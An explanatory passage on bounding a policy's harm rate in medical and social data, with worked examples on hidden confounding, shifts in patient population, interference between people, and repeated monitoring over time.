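Suppose half of the patients in a set of records received a drug, and 5% of those did badly. If there is no confounding, the harm rate is at most 5%, well within a claimed limit of 10%. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) allows confounding of any strength among a limited share of people. In the worst case, none of these people were treated and all of them would have done badly on the drug. If they make up 5% of the population, the bound rises to 5% + 0.95 × 5%, or 9.75%, which is still within the limit. If they make up 6%, the bound exceeds 10% and the data no longer support the claim.

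He and Li instead allow confounding everywhere but limit its strength. Their parameter Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden characteristic can change the odds of treatment among people with the same covariates. In the example, the 10% limit holds as long as Γ is below about 3.4. Neither analysis can measure how much confounding there is, so someone who knows how the hospital's doctors choose treatments has to judge whether a share of 5% or a factor of 3.4 is plausible.

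### A different population

A policy can also exceed its harm limit because the mix of patients changes. Suppose 15% of patients over eighty and 3% of younger patients have bad outcomes under treatment, and the policy treats everybody. If the older group made up 10% of the trial, the upper bound on harm is 4.2%. If it makes up 30% of the hospital's patients, the bound is 6.6%, so a 5% limit certified in the trial may no longer hold.

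The remedy is to reweight the trial data, as Jin and Egami do for calibration data. Each older trial participant gets a weight of 3, and each younger one a weight of about 0.78. This assumes that the trial included every kind of patient the hospital sees, and that people with the same covariates have the same chances in the trial and at the hospital. Reweighting also makes Hoeffding's margin three times as wide.

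Wu and Mao's method instead assumes that people with the same untreated outcome respond to treatment in the same way in the earlier trials and the new population, which reweighting does not require. If the new population has only untreated records, an analyst can take q from the trials and estimate the harm of treating everyone as μ0(1 − q), using the new population's μ0. The populations may differ in unrecorded ways that affect how people do without treatment.

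### People who affect one another

The harm rate is defined on the assumption that treating one person does not affect another. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and half of them get counselling. If 35 of those counselled find work and 15 of the others do, the measured gain in a trial is 40 percentage points. But the number of jobs is fixed, so without the programme 25 of the uncounselled group would have found work on average, instead of 15. The programme therefore left at least ten people without a job they would otherwise have had. The usual definition of harm counts none of them, because the policy did not treat them.

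One remedy is to randomly assign whole towns to use the policy or not, then compare the two groups. The same bounds then cover everyone in a town, including people the policy leaves untreated. This requires that towns do not affect one another, and the margin of error depends mainly on the number of towns, which may be small.

When only individual data are available, analysts usually assume that other people's treatments affect a person only through a summary, called an exposure mapping, such as the share of neighbours treated. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) derives bounds for when this summary is wrong. Such bounds are useful only if the analyst can say roughly how wrong the summary might be.

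### Looking at the results repeatedly

A hospital that keeps randomising some patients may want to recalculate the bound every month. If the average of W is just above the limit, each test has up to a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the policy. Over twelve months of separate tests, the chance of wrongly certifying it at least once can reach 46%.

A simple solution is to divide the 5% among the looks in advance. If look k gets a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of it, the fractions never add up to more than one, however long the monitoring lasts. The twelfth look then has a failure probability of 0.03%, and with 15,000 people by that point, the Hoeffding margin is 0.033 instead of 0.02. Other "anytime-valid" methods let an analyst look after every patient and stop at any moment. Piccininni and colleagues cite work by Malenica and colleagues that uses this kind of inference in single-patient trials.

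A test that allows for repeated looks can still miss a rise in harm. If the upper bound on harm is 3% for ten months and then jumps to 10% for two, the average over the year is 4.2%, which still looks compatible with a 5% limit. To catch the jump, the hospital has to test recent months separately and set aside part of its 5% false-alarm probability for those tests. With fewer patients in each test, it may take several more months to tell a real increase from chance.
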